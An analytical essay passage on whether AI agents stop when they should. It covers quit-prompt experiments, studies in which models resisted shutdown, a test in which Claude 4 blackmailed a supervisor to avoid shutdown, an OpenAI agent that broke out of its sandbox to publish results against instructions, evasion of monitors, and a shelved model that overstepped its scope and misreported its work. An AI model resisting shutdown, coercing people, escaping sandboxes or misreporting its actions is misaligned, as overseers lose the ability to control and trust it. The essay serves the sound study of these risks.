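- The simple prompt added that the agent could quit at any time if it wanted to.
- The specified prompt told the agent that it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, or if it needed more information or knowledge to act safely.

A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu or the details of the experiment wrote the rules in the specified prompt, so they were not tailored to the test. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

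Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The explicit rules raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models, as these five show.

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, with rules | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
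| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell by 0.03 on average, but the results differed between proprietary and open-weight models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. A company that uses a proprietary model can therefore expect a larger gain in safety and a larger loss in helpfulness than the overall averages.

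Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three-quarters of its tasks and remained nearly as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled badly anyway. Claude 4 Sonnet's baseline helpfulness score was only 1.05 out of 3, so it had little room to fall. Quitting might reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work, because ToolEmu's tasks are chosen for their risks. The results also do not show how often the same rules would make an agent abandon a safe task. Taken literally, the first rule would stop the migrating agent at a 2% risk, where continuing is worth 5.8, because the agent cannot rule out negative consequences.

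The experiment also lacks a control prompt that asks for safety without mentioning quitting. Plaut, who worked on it, points out that the specified prompt both offers a way to quit and tells the agent to be careful. Without the control, researchers can't separate these two effects. He plans to add one.

The published scores suggest that quitting does not explain the whole improvement. With the explicit rules, GPT-5 quit 11.8% of its tasks. If all of those runs had improved from the worst safety score to the best, the average would have risen by 0.118 × 3 = 0.35. The actual rise was 0.33, close to that limit, even though GPT-5's baseline was already 1.78. The prompt therefore probably also made it more careful in the tasks it continued. Llama 3.3 70B never quit with the simple prompt, yet its safety score rose by 0.10. That rise must come from the prompt's other effects or from chance, so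 similarly small differences elsewhere in the results need caution.

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", because simply offering them a way out had so little effect. But the simple prompt allowed the agents to stop if they wanted to without giving them a reason to, and a model trained to complete tasks may reasonably treat that as permission it does not need. Even so, both Claude models quit about a third of their tasks with the simple prompt, while GPT-5 quit fewer than one in a hundred.

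The explicit rules gave the agents no new information about the bank accounts or the locks. Many models still behaved much more safely with the rules, so they must have been able to recognise at least some of the risks. The baseline agents either gave those risks too little weight (faulty utilities) or did not look for them (faulty estimates). The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

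### Stopping on request

The quit prompts test an agent's own judgement about when to stop, while a shutdown order tests whether it will stop when someone else decides it should.

According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive study of the second question is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

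In this first version, the models had instructions to finish the problems but none to accept shutdown. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the model was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

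That last instruction is a verbal version of the strict priority that some theorists want to build into an agent's utilities. It worked almost every time in Grok 4, but a strict priority would have no exceptions. At a 2% failure rate, about 20 of every 1,000 agents given such an order would keep working.

An instruction to allow shutdown eliminated GPT-5's resistance, but in the quitting experiment, explicit rules for quitting led it to quit only 12% of its tasks. That rate does not show that GPT-5 ignored the rules, because some of the tasks may not have called for quitting. A quitting rule also requires an agent to recognise a dangerous situation, whereas an order to shut down specifies when to stop.

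An agent might also try to influence whether anyone orders a shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. In Carey and Everitt's terms, that agent interfered with the human's request, while the maths test measured what agents do once they know that shutdown is coming, so good results on one test would not guarantee good results on the other.

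### Are unclear instructions to blame?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue that the models in the maths test were trying to follow conflicting instructions. The user had asked them to solve the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediately accepting shutdown as a failure.

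Gemini accepted shutdown 7% of the time when it had no advance instruction about it. When the instructions said to comply with any shutdown message, this rose to 84%. When they also said that shutdown took priority over the problems and explained how to accept it, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when the message added that a newer model would replace it. With the clearer instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in every run.

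In another version, the order to shut down arrived only after the models had submitted their answers. All three then complied every time, even with the original instructions. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions would have had reason to resist here too, so the result supports the explanation that the models were trying to finish the task.

No failures in 1,000 runs is good evidence that the failure rate in this test is below about 0.3%, but it does not show that the rate is zero or that the same wording would work elsewhere. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that it would. They also leave open the possibility that the models have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. They mainly conclude that too many other things influence behaviour in this test for it to measure such a preference.

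Their explanation does not remove the shutdown problem, which never depended on a desire to survive. Like the migrating agent, the models in the maths test had a reason to resist simply because stopping would leave their task unfinished. A clearer instruction can override a goal that comes from a user's instructions, but it may not be enough if training has given the agent a strong tendency to finish. Researchers could test this by training models to pursue a particular goal, then ordering them to shut down without any conflicting instructions.

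Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this tells us much about whether agents would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on solving problems.
- The evidence comes from one study of one task.
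- The stubborn resistance was mostly limited to Grok 4, one model out of 13.
- Clearer instructions and explanations eliminated resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

The first two reasons are strong. A model that keeps solving maths problems might still stop after a warning of disaster. The third needs qualifying, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs until they were instructed to allow shutdown. The three models that resisted so often were also the most capable of the 13, so the study gives little reason to expect resistance to disappear as models improve.

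The fourth reason shows that developers have an effective remedy for these models in this test, but only if someone writes the right instruction beforehand. Thorstad recommends making shutdown requests clear and explaining them, especially where a catastrophe is possible, but an operator who sees an agent deleting a database may have time to type only "stop". For such emergencies, developers would have to put the priority of shutdown into the agent's standing instructions, or train the agent so thoroughly that a single word would be enough to stop it.

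### Persistence in 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since built agents that work for much longer without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company used internally for long research tasks. When earlier models ran into the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed environment they worked in, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

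In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming contest only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which said to post them to a public website. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent about an hour finding a weakness and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

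As in the maths test, the model had conflicting instructions. Confusion might explain why it chose the wrong place to publish, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier. A cautious agent would have taken the barrier as evidence that it had misunderstood and asked the user.

Persistence can make an agent more dangerous even if its individual attempts are no more skilful. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 1% chance of success. An agent that tries once gets through 1% of the time, while one that tries up to 200 times gets through 87% of the time. Restrictions that were adequate for agents that gave up easily may therefore fail against persistent ones. Some earlier models may have stayed within their limits only because they gave up.

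OpenAI suspended access to the model while it developed new tests and safeguards. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. The prompt experiments measured behaviour in much shorter tasks, so an agent that followed a rule about quitting in those experiments may still lose track of it several hours into a run.

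OpenAI also added a monitor that watches the whole course of a run, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the agent and let the user decide whether to continue. Like a shutdown timer, it does not rely on the agent to stop itself. When OpenAI reran a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and in July reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since. The first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

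A more capable model can stay within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports this for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as deleting data, in realistic tests of office work and web browsing.

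These are the developer's own results, and they measure misbehaviour in general, not how often Astra stops or asks when something blocks its way. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol does, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests of actions rather than reasoning make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement.

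### Giving up and staying in scope

A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking users for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times did not accurately report what it had done.

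The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness". This includes a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of getting agents to push through obstacles while staying within their permitted scope (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*). She said more generally, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

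It is not yet known whether training the model not to give up caused it to overstep its limits. The two changes appeared together, but the news reports give no measurements, and OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause. Developers may be able to improve a model's abilities without making this problem worse, since OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at staying in scope.

A simple calculation shows how such a side effect could arise. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100 tasks in which it meets an obstacle. In 90 of them, another permitted attempt has a 30% chance of success. In the other 10, the agent can finish only by doing something it isn't permitted to do. If finishing earns 1 and stopping earns 0, persisting earns a total of 27 on average in the first group and up to 10 in the second. The reward favours persisting in both groups, although the developer wants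 the agent to stop in the second.

A penalty of 20 for exceeding its permission would discourage the agent only if the grader caught it often enough. If the grader catches a fraction *d* of the violations, and the others succeed, each violation is worth (1 − *d*) − 20*d* = 1 − 21*d* on average. The agent gains by continuing unless *d* is above about 4.8%. A grader that checks only the finished work might catch fewer than that.

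The developer could instead give the agent a reward of 0.5 for stopping and asking. If the agent received this for every obstacle, it would also stop at the 90 that it could legitimately try to overcome, because 0.5 is more than the 0.3 it expects from another attempt, and users would call it lazy. To prevent this, the developer has to reward asking only where the agent lacks permission, which means deciding for each training task which ways around the obstacle are allowed.
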